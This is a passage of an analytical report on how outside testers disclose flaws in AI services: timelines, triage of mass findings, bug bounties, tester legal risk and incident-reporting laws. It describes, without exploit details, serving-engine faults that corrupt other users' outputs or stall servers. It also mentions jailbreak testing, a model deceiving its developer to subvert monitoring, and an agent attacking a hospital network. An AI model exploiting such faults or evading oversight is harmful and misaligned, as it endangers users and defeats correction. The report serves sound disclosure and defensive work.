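Evaluators who work inside the companies also face the question of who controls publication. The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and be transparent about their findings and the terms of their access. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

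### GRIEF, a case for strict secrecy

Some findings call for nearly as much caution as traditional software security flaws. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the software that runs language models on servers and shares a machine's capacity among many users. They used fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically varied inputs and watches for failures. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and combination of requests as well as their content, because some faults appear only when several valid requests overlap.

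GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities in two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, although the paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13. The developers confirmed ten, and two have received CVE numbers. One fault lets a request disturb the stored state behind another user's request. A model correctly counted 87 baby outfits when it ran alone, but when the triggering request ran alongside it, it answered 63 in fluent prose with no error message. Another fault let a single client stall a shared server. Other users' requests normally received their first token in about 12 milliseconds, but during 47 minutes of interference only 16 requests received a first token.

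On a commercial service, that test would have cut off paying customers. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments only on servers they controlled, which was possible because the engines are open source. Someone auditing Claude or AI Overviews has no private copy to experiment on, and can only keep the volume of queries low and stop when other users might suffer.

The researchers also checked their findings before reporting them. GRIEF replays a suspicious run under controlled conditions and looks for the first token at which the two outputs differ. Let L(y) be the log-probability of the original token in the replay, and L(y′) that of the token that replaced it. GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless if the original token is among the N most probable and

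L(y′) − L(y) < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Two nearly tied tokens can easily swap places by chance. A large gap suggests that the server did something wrong.

Zhao and colleagues reported all their findings to the affected projects through the projects' own channels. Their paper came out while some disclosures were still in progress, so it describes the effects and the general mechanism but leaves out links to the reports, exact requests and scripts for reproducing the faults. They are releasing the fuzzer with harmless examples, and will add details of specific vulnerabilities only when disclosure is complete and release is appropriate. This approach seems right for faults of this kind, because the public learns that shared servers can corrupt answers while companies that haven't yet installed a patch get some protection. But nobody can say exactly when disclosure of a fault in open-source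 software is complete, since each company that runs the software updates it on its own schedule.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases make Transluce's factors easier to assess. In the first, a translation service drops the word "not" from a railway's rule that a cheap ticket is not valid before 9:30, so foreign passengers risk a fine. In the second, a chatbot repeatedly gives wrong advice about blood test results. In the third, a fault in an assistant lets one customer retrieve another's conversations.

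| | Ticket rule | Medical advice | Data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific fix? | Yes for this sentence, uncertain for similar ones | Withholding answers is possible, correcting the model may be hard | Usually |
| Is the provider likely to fix it in time? | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably |
| Would secrecy protect the public? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| What follows | Publish at once and notify the same day | The factors conflict | Private notice, then publication within 60 days |

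There is little reason to wait with the ticket rule, because a warning would help passengers but not attackers. The factors concern developers and hosts, but the railway may be able to act faster than either. If it displays the translation on its own website, it can post a correct one within hours. The tester should phone the railway even if Transluce's policy wouldn't require it.

The usual kind of leak is also an easy case because it meets all three conditions for a security vulnerability. Transluce would apply the 60-day limit without needing the factors for behavioral flaws, though sixty days may be too long if the provider can switch off the faulty feature at once. The policy is less clear if the model has memorized personal data during training and nobody knows how to remove it. Without a feasible fix, the leak doesn't meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, so the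 developer is no longer generally promised advance notice. Yet an attacker could exploit this leak for longer than one that can be fixed. The third factor and the exception for dangerous information would probably still lead Transluce to withhold the details, but it would be simpler to define security vulnerabilities by what an attacker can do with them.

Medical advice is the difficult case. The possibility of a quick partial fix favors giving notice, while the benefit of a warning favors publication. Some simple arithmetic can help. Let h be the number of harmful answers a day, s the share of that harm which a public warning would prevent, and a the additional harm a day from attackers who learn of the flaw through the publication. Suppose the repair takes Tₙ days after a private notice, or Tₚ days after publication. Publishing at once does less harm if

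((1 − s)h + a) Tₚ < h Tₙ.

If the repair takes equally long whether the provider or the public is told first, the tester should publish right away when the warning would prevent more harm than attackers would cause by using the published information.

Attackers gain nothing from wrong advice about blood tests, so a = 0. Suppose a service gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, a warning prevents 5% of the harm, and the repair takes ten days. Publication then reduces the total from 10,000 harmful answers to the equivalent of 9,500. But if public attention shortens the repair to three days, the total falls to 2,850. The provider's speed matters far more here than the warning. Now suppose a leak exposes ten conversations a day by accident, and 500 more a day once attackers know about it. Over ten days, it would expose 100 conversations if kept secret and about 5,100 if publicized. If attackers already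 know about the leak, publication adds little harm and the case for secrecy mostly disappears.

There is little evidence on how quickly providers act in private. Google removed some of its liver-test summaries after a newspaper wrote about them. None of the three companies in the Gender Shades audit released a new version in the 52 days before their names became public. OpenAI, by contrast, repaired its shared prompt cache before the researchers published. These few cases fit Transluce's distinction, since the leak was repaired in private and the behavioral flaws weren't. For wrong medical advice, a few days' notice to check the facts seems defensible, but a 60-day embargo doesn't.

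### Delay, publicity and false findings

Critics of advance notice object that it gives a provider time to draft a rebuttal, or to fix the reported examples and announce that the problem is solved. A tester can limit this by setting the publication date in the first message and withholding some examples. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that readers don't depend on the company's account of the findings. Advance notice can also help the public, since a provider that has had time to investigate can tell users what to do.

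Delay is a more serious problem when extensions are easy to get. Transluce's requirement that the provider make a good-faith effort helps if the tester asks for evidence of that effort, such as a test version of the repair. A provider that only says it needs more time hasn't met the requirement.

The objection that publication helps attackers is strong for data leaks but weak for most false answers. Some flaws that Transluce classes as behavioral fall in between because abusers could still exploit them, such as when a chatbot can be prompted to groom minors. For these flaws, the tester can publish the failure rate and a general description, and give the prompts only to the provider.

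The best reason to contact a provider before publishing a flaw that no attacker could use is that the finding may be false. In the tests of LLMorph, 38% of the manually checked flags were false alarms, so a tester who published every flag would make many false accusations and might drive users to a worse service. Contacting the provider is especially useful when the cause is inside the service. For example, Hugging Face could probably have spotted the missing space in its Mistral answers faster than an outsider. The tester should still check the findings before contacting the provider, as Zhao and colleagues did, because a provider has an interest in calling them false.

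A provider's denial shouldn't block publication either. Google's clinicians defended many of the liver-test summaries that a patient charity considered dangerous, and readers could judge that dispute better if they saw both arguments. If a published claim turns out to be wrong, the correction needs to reach the people who saw the claim. SecureBio commits to publishing errata when it discovers errors in its reports or changes its mind.

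## What should be done when a program finds more errors than anyone can handle?

Coordinated disclosure developed around cases in which one finder reports one fault to one vendor, who repairs it. A program that tests an AI service can flag 1,800 suspected errors in a day, as in the earlier example of 10,000 metamorphic tests. At first nobody knows how many different faults caused them, which company is responsible for each fault, or whether a repair exists.

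If an employee of the provider needs ten minutes to check each flag, 1,800 flags take 300 hours, which is a full working day for 38 people. At the false-positive rate that Cho and colleagues measured, employees would spend 114 of those hours on acceptable answers. If the tester instead sorts the flags into 20 patterns and sends five examples of each, the provider can check all 100 examples in about 17 hours.

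Part of this saving only moves work to the tester, who now has to sort the flags and check that the patterns are real. Nobody at the provider reads the other 1,700 flags. One of the 1,800 answers might tell a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and any method of reducing the number of flags has to ensure that the provider still sees that answer.

### What has happened in software security

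AI already finds faults in software by the thousand, and the people who receive the reports have begun to limit submissions. In July 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts code for software developers, split its bug bounty in two. An invitation-only program for researchers with a record of good findings pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw, while the public program pays $5,000. Newcomers to the public program can make up to four submissions before they have to show a track record. GitHub attributed this limit to the volume of low-effort and AI-generated reports. In an earlier post, it had told researchers that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones.

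*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has accepted no new reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software since October 1, 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It had already tried demanding stronger proof, such as a merged patch, according to daily.dev. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Google still accepts reports about the program's supply chain and runs a separate bounty for AI products. Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

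The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, also paused its payouts. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the bounty platform HackerOne said flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. Node.js, a widely used project, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them.

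Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, writes on his blog that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026, and that the harder problem now is the high volume of good ones. In another post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he says that Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in a single email on November 5. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

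Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% were what the email called them. This may partly explain why Google and Stenberg describe the flood of reports so differently, since a bounty program can reject a report as invalid even if it describes a real bug. A bounty of up to $31,337 probably also attracts more guesswork.

The best figures on volume come from Anthropic (2026), which tracks the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By November 2 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The maintainers' progress looks much worse. Anthropic's figures for May, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, allow a comparison:

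| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. Some of the rest will never need a patch, and Anthropic may not notice every repair. The count of reports also leaves out some that Anthropic sent by mistake. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others.

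Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. At the time, in May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch, so the average presumably leaves out the slower repairs. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The 94.2% should also be read with care because it includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of them in the two highest categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for ranking vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

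OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program that checks findings before maintainers see them. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity, then report what is left and help write the patches. By June they had identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI gives no exact counts, so nobody can calculate a success rate, but it admits that its models "produce a high volume of false positives" and considers the manual review essential.

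### Does this apply to wrong answers?

All of this evidence concerns software bugs. No provider has published comparable figures for wrong answers found in large numbers. The closest figures are small and old, and come from Google. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) counted just over 140 reports about the company's generative AI products in a year, about one in six of which led a product team to act. An automated tester could send that many reports within hours.

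The comparison holds on the basic point that a machine can produce a finding with almost no effort, while a person needs time to decide whether it matters. Testers in both fields also tend to overstate severity. Duplicates are a problem in both, but probably a worse one for AI services, because one weakness can produce any number of differently worded wrong answers.

AI services differ from open-source projects like curl in several ways, some of which favor the AI provider. Forty-five bugs in curl may need 45 repairs, but a single change to a system prompt or a search filter might correct hundreds of answers. Reporting errors by pattern should therefore save more work for AI services than for curl. AI providers are also usually companies with paid staff, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

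In other respects, wrong answers are harder to handle than a crash in curl. They are harder to reproduce and easier to dispute, and outsiders can't write the patch. Google no longer accepts some bug reports and now refers the people who send them to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source code, but nobody outside Google can submit an improvement to Gemini.

### Open-ended timelines

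A vendor can't fix hundreds of errors by one deadline, so OpenAI doesn't set one. Under its outbound disclosure policy, a security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer of the faulty software. OpenAI then usually publishes only with that organization's explicit consent.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure timelines "open-ended by default". The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which would take longer to repair properly and need closer cooperation with maintainers. This concern is reasonable, because a provider that received 1,800 separate reports under a 60-day limit like Transluce's would have to close 30 a day, and hurried repairs can be bad ones.

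Without a deadline, a vendor may never act. Publication is often the only pressure a finder can apply, and users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. OpenAI partly addresses this by reserving the right to publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached, or if the vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence". But OpenAI alone decides what counts as diligence, so vendors can't tell how long they have, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is still giving a vendor time or has forgotten about the flaw.

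Keeping a flaw secret also gives less protection when many people have the tools to find it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An OpenAI partner found one with an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz independently found both. An attacker could presumably have found them too.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027. The target drops from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain before sending a large number of findings to one project.

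This seems the better design, because it relieves maintainers of the volume without letting them stay silent indefinitely. Its weakness is that unreported bugs pile up with the finder. Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report, and the maintainer's deadline doesn't start running until the report arrives. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so some of the work on those reports was wasted. Deadlines don't guarantee repairs either. Anthropic's reports carried a 90-day limit, and only about one in eight had a known patch, though for many of them the limit had not yet passed.

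For wrong answers, a tester can set a date for each pattern instead of one for the whole batch. Twenty patterns in 60 days would give a provider three days for each, and the tester can put the most harmful first. Most of these flaws don't need an embargo, so the date is mainly a promise of when the provider will reply.

### Grouping the reports and checking the groups

Sorting errors into patterns predates today's language models. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) describe a system called Deblinder in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*. They built it for developers who receive hundreds or thousands of complaints about a model. They note that one good report can be enough to find and fix an ordinary software bug, but a developer needs many examples to see a systematic failure in a model, which produces no error log showing what went wrong.

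Their main example was a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. It was right more than 99% of the time. The researchers collected 163 reports by showing some of its mistakes to online workers, who wrote a sentence about why they thought the model had failed, such as that the glasses had no rims. Deblinder picks out key phrases and arranges them on a map so that those with similar meanings, such as "frames" and "rims", are close together. The developer looks for clusters, reads the reports behind them and writes down a hypothesis, for example that the model misses glasses with clear frames.

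The hypothesis might be false even if many reports support it. Failure reports include no successes, so clear frames may come up often just because many people wear them. Deblinder therefore lets the developer run the model on new photographs that fit the description. If the model misses 30 of 100 people with clear frames and 3 of 100 with dark ones, clear frames are a weak spot. If it misses three in both groups, the cluster only reflected how common clear frames are.

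The workers may also have misjudged the cause. Perhaps the people with clear frames were all wearing them low on the nose. To check, the developer can darken the frames in a photo editor and run the model again. If the model still misses the glasses, the clear frames probably weren't the reason.

Ten people with experience in machine learning tried Deblinder for up to an hour each, and all of them found consistent failures. The classifier improved when it was retrained on more pictures of the kinds they had identified. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because eight of the ten were doctoral students and the task had an obvious right answer. Cabrera and colleagues limit the method to cases in which users can understand the input and see the output.

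Both checks also work for text. If many flags concern blood tests, the tester can write 100 new questions about blood tests and 100 about blood pressure, and compare the error rates. The tester can also add the patient's age and sex to the questions the service answered wrongly. If most of the answers become correct, the missing details were part of the problem. A language model can now do the sorting, as in MultiMon, which Deblinder left to the developer, but the resulting groups need the same checks.

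On Deblinder's map, phrases that people mention more often appear larger and darker, so a lone report of a dangerous dose would appear in the smallest and faintest type. The developer could still find it by searching, but would have to think of the right word first.

### A batch report

A report built from checked groups can be fairly short. For each pattern, it would give a description, five examples, the failure rates on new questions and on a comparison group, and a test generator. The generator is a small program that writes more questions of the same kind and applies the tester's rule for judging the answers. For the liver tests, it might combine 20 test names with ten ways of asking for a normal range. The provider can run the generator before and after a repair, while the tester holds back some questions to check whether the repair generalizes.

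Experience with software suggests that recipients would welcome this. Stenberg asks for a reproducer (a script that triggers the fault) and a short first paragraph written by a person. If the reporter leaves out the reproducer, the project has to write one, because it needs one to test the fix. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google has told researchers the most effective reports contain only a reproducer and the files needed to validate the bug.

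The tester should check the five examples for each pattern by hand. If 38% of flags are false alarms, the chance that five picked at random are all real is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. About nine in ten patterns in the report would therefore include at least one false alarm, and an engineer who opened that one first might stop reading. To get five real examples, the tester has to check about eight flags per pattern, or 160 in all, which takes about 27 hours. False alarms tend to cluster, so some patterns will take longer and others will contain only false alarms.

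Attaching the full list of 1,800 flags, clearly marked as unchecked, takes little effort. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic for its unreviewed findings, and 3,225 of the 5,087 it has reported went to maintainers directly. A provider with good tools of its own may also want the unchecked list. But the tester should ask first, and should never treat the attachment as a warning about any particular error.

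### What happens to the dangerous answer?

If 1,800 flags are sorted into 20 patterns, the average pattern has 90. Suppose the overdose answer is in a group of that size called "wrong numbers in health advice". If the tester picks five examples at random, the answer has a one in 18 chance of reaching the provider. Removing duplicates can lower that chance, because the 90 answers look like copies of one fault, and a program that keeps only one may keep a slightly wrong calorie count. The tester should therefore remove duplicates from the list of examples but keep them in the data, and should use the most harmful answer in each group to represent it.

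Ranking errors helps only if harm comes before frequency. A simple score multiplies the number of relevant queries by the failure rate and the harm per failure, but an outsider has to guess the number of queries and can only roughly estimate the harm. Sorting by the number of flags instead would put the overdose last. It is safer to sort first by the severity of the worst plausible outcome, and to use frequency only to order errors of similar severity. The provider should then rank the errors again, because Claude's ratings were so far from the maintainers'.

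Verifying everything before sending anything would delay the warning. If one person checks the flags in the order they arrived and the overdose is number 1,500, reaching it will take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Agreed limits on volume also delay warnings unless they include an exemption. Anthropic exempts flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but an overdose has no attacker, so an agreement about wrong answers would need an exemption for severe harm. GitHub's limit on newcomers has the same gap, since someone who has used up four submissions on trivial bugs might find a critical one next.

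In July 2026 curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. They needed the break, and Stenberg knows of no harm that resulted. On September 15 Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, shortened their release cycle by two weeks and released the fix on October 14. If the report had arrived in early July, however, they might not have opened it for a month.

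Publishing an aggregate error rate helps people choose between services, and nobody has to triage the errors first. But it doesn't expose rare, serious errors, because a failure rate of 2.7% looks the same whether or not one of the failures recommended a lethal dose.

Machines can do much of the sorting. Trail of Bits uses agents to discard duplicates and likely false alarms before engineers look at the rest, and HackerOne has introduced automated validation for its customers, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The risk is that the machine discards a dangerous error. Suppose it throws out 1,500 of the 1,800 flags, including the overdose, and a person checks a random 100 of those. The check has only a one in 15 chance of catching the overdose. Even if it finds nothing dangerous, the discards could still contain about 45 dangerous answers. A second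 model may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Machines also can't take over the repair yet, judging by a study of AI-written security patches that Keith Hoodlet co-authored, which found that half of them don't work (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

A separate, faster process for grave errors seems to work best, with a person reading every flag before any are grouped. The reader asks only whether someone could be badly hurt if the answer were wrong. At 20 seconds each, 1,800 flags take ten hours. Curl's experience suggests that such quick judgments are feasible, since its team could rapidly place over 90% of submissions below high severity. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked for those lesser reports in public, where anyone can help with them, and has kept the private channel for serious ones. OpenAI also handled the PHP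 flaws separately, with two months of coordinated work by maintainers and security companies.

The ten hours bring the tester's total to about 37 hours, still far below 300. The tester would repeat the overdose question a few times to see how often the answer recurs, then report it to the provider separately that same day. A hurried reader will sometimes miss a subtle danger, so a model should also screen the flags, and either the reader or the model should be able to mark an answer for same-day reporting.

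### Who should pay for verification?

At $50 an hour, checking 1,800 flags costs $15,000, and the tester's 37 hours cost $1,850. There is a strong case for making the finder pay when the software is open source, because otherwise a company with a powerful model can use up the free time of volunteers who never asked for its help. OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less accepted this by paying outside firms to review findings. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI have also given $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the surge of reports, according to daily.dev. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting another $35 million into a fund for open-source security, but in credits, which presumably pay for the use of its models and not for people who can judge the results.

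A commercial AI service is a different case because the provider earns money from the answers and holds the logs that would show how often real users meet an error, while the tester may be a small nonprofit or a graduate student. But the tester decides how many flags to send, and has no reason to stop if sending them takes no effort. A fair division would make the tester responsible for checking the examples and the patterns, and the provider responsible for finding out how far each pattern extends. For serious errors, the provider should investigate even a poorly checked report, because a false alarm takes ten minutes of its time.

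If testers can't afford their share, providers could contribute to a common fund, as long as they have no say in which findings it supports. An app that three people built on another company's model is closer to the open-source case, and that company is better able to pay.

It may take the least work overall for the provider to run the tests itself. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to their fixing their own code. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a similar effort, in which the foundation scans its own projects with the help of a donation from Anthropic. If a tester gives the provider of an AI service the generator, the provider can do the same, producing as many examples as its engineers can use. The provider does not have to publish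 what it finds, so the tester should still run the generator from time to time and publish the failure rate.

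## What does the law allow testers to do and require providers to report?

An AI provider can close the account of a tester who runs a question generator against its live service, even if the testing benefits the public. In a few situations, the tester may also be breaking the law. The legal risk depends mostly on how the tester gets access to the service and what the test produces.

### What breaks a contract

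Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service, which usually restrict automated use. Google's terms, for instance, prohibit automated access that violates the machine-readable instructions on its websites, and those instructions prohibit programs from accessing search results. Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews probably broke this rule. Paid APIs allow automated use, but rate limits still cap the number of requests and usage policies restrict their content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, even if the tester only wants to report those outputs.

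A provider could sue over such a breach, but it would seldom recover much money from a small study, and closing the tester's account is easier. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that enforcing the terms could shut out researchers and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. A ban can ruin a study halfway through, because the tester can no longer check whether a repair worked.

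### What may break the law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Courts have mostly rejected the view that every breach of a website's terms violates the act, which would make many ordinary audits crimes. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, and a federal court held that violating a site's terms would not by itself violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

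A tester who complies with the CFAA can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ probably had not violated the CFAA by collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Continuing after an explicit refusal is riskier. In an earlier case, the same appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it in writing to stop.

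Testers also face a risk under Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on bias and other flaws in generative AI. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mostly from providers' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201. But in December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, under Section 1201, alleging that it had evaded a system that blocks bots. An auditor of AI Overviews who evaded the same system could face the same claim.

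| What the tester does | Breach of contract? | Breach of US law? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary questions through a paid API, within its limits | No | Unlikely |
| Sends automated queries to a public page whose terms forbid them | Probably | Unlikely |
| Opens new accounts to continue after a ban | Yes | Possibly, under the CFAA |
| Defeats a system that blocks bots | Yes | Possibly, under the CFAA or Section 1201 |
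| Retrieves other users' conversations | Yes | Probably, unless the provider authorized the test |
| Deliberately overloads a shared server | Yes | Probably, since the CFAA also covers intentional damage |

### What a safe harbor can promise

A safe harbor removes some of this risk. The provider declares that testing within its rules is authorized, which weakens a CFAA claim, and promises not to sue. But a provider can give up only its own claims, so its promise doesn't bind prosecutors, users whose data the tester sees, or another company that hosts the model. The provider may also still suspend the tester's account.

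Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. This policy may not cover people who test for flattery or false medical advice, because these aren't security flaws, though such testing rarely requires entering a forbidden part of a computer.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two broader protections for good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted disclosure practices. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by having universities vet researchers or by giving researchers a fair way to appeal.

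In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can adopt to give testers some legal protection. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. It covers only systems that the adopting company controls, so a tester who reaches a model through another company's app may need permission from both companies.

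Providers' own promises are often narrower because they are part of a disclosure or bounty program with a limited scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these protections may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, which many providers exclude from their security channels. They may not clearly apply to hallucinations either. A tester who follows a program's rules while breaking into other people's conversations may therefore have clearer protection than one who counts false answers about blood tests.

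Protection from account bans is harder to win, since providers also use bans to stop real attackers, who may send much the same prompts. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that legal risks might still discourage research despite existing safe harbors. They also describe a right under EU law that doesn't depend on a provider's goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, and this right could cover AI features built into those platforms. The research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used it to ask Microsoft for data about its Copilot assistant. Such data could help show how often real users encounter an error.

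### Material that is illegal to possess

Good faith may not be a defense if a test produces child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, because merely possessing it can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and credit only the AI Incident Database with guidance on such material, although Google's program directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

Automated testing makes this worse, because a program that saves every output will store an illegal image before anyone looks at it. People who test image or video generators should avoid prompts that might produce such material. If it appears anyway, they should stop the test, avoid copying or forwarding the file, and ask a lawyer or the relevant hotline what to do with it. The provider's permission doesn't protect them, because only legislation can create an exception. The British government proposed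 one for authorized testers in November 2025.

### What providers must report

The law asks much less of providers than testers might expect. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems are mainly those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or as safety components of regulated products. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

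- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead apply to developers of frontier models. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, these are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

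- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The California deadlines below come from the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

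| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred |
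| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California |
| Start date | August 2, 2026, but see below | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The EU's reporting requirement in Article 73 probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendment doesn't explain how a provider could owe a report about a high-risk system before those rules apply.

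Under the amendment, some reports also go to the AI Office, including those about high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Separately, Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to that office without undue delay.

### One wrong answer under the three laws

In the earlier example, a chatbot tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If a tester finds this answer before anyone acts on it, none of these laws requires anyone to report it.

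If a parent follows the advice and the child ends up in intensive care, the harm is serious enough to meet the EU definition. But a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. Article 55 might apply if the answer came from one of the most powerful models. A system that ranks emergency calls, however, is on the EU's high-risk list. Once the postponed rules apply, if such a system wrongly rated the parent's call as minor and the child died, its provider would have at most ten days to report the death.

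In California and New York, the provider would not have to report the same wrong answer even if it had injured 60 children, because bad medical advice isn't one of the kinds of conduct that count toward a catastrophic risk. An error would cross the threshold if it were part of conduct that does count, for example if an unsupervised agent mistook a hospital network for a test environment and attacked it, killing more than 50 patients.

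The provision on deception doesn't require an injury, but it would rarely cover an auditor's findings. It applies only when a model deceives its developer, not a user, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception. For both reasons, it wouldn't cover a Petri transcript in which a model lies to a simulated customer.

### Can an outsider's report trigger a duty?

Proof of a flaw usually isn't enough to require a report, because these laws cover events that have already happened. But an outsider may be the first to tell a provider about such an event. In New York, a well-documented message from a tester or a victim's family could give the developer enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which would start the 72-hour reporting period. In California, a developer could argue that it hadn't discovered the incident until it finished investigating the message.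 An unopened email probably wouldn't start the reporting period in either state.

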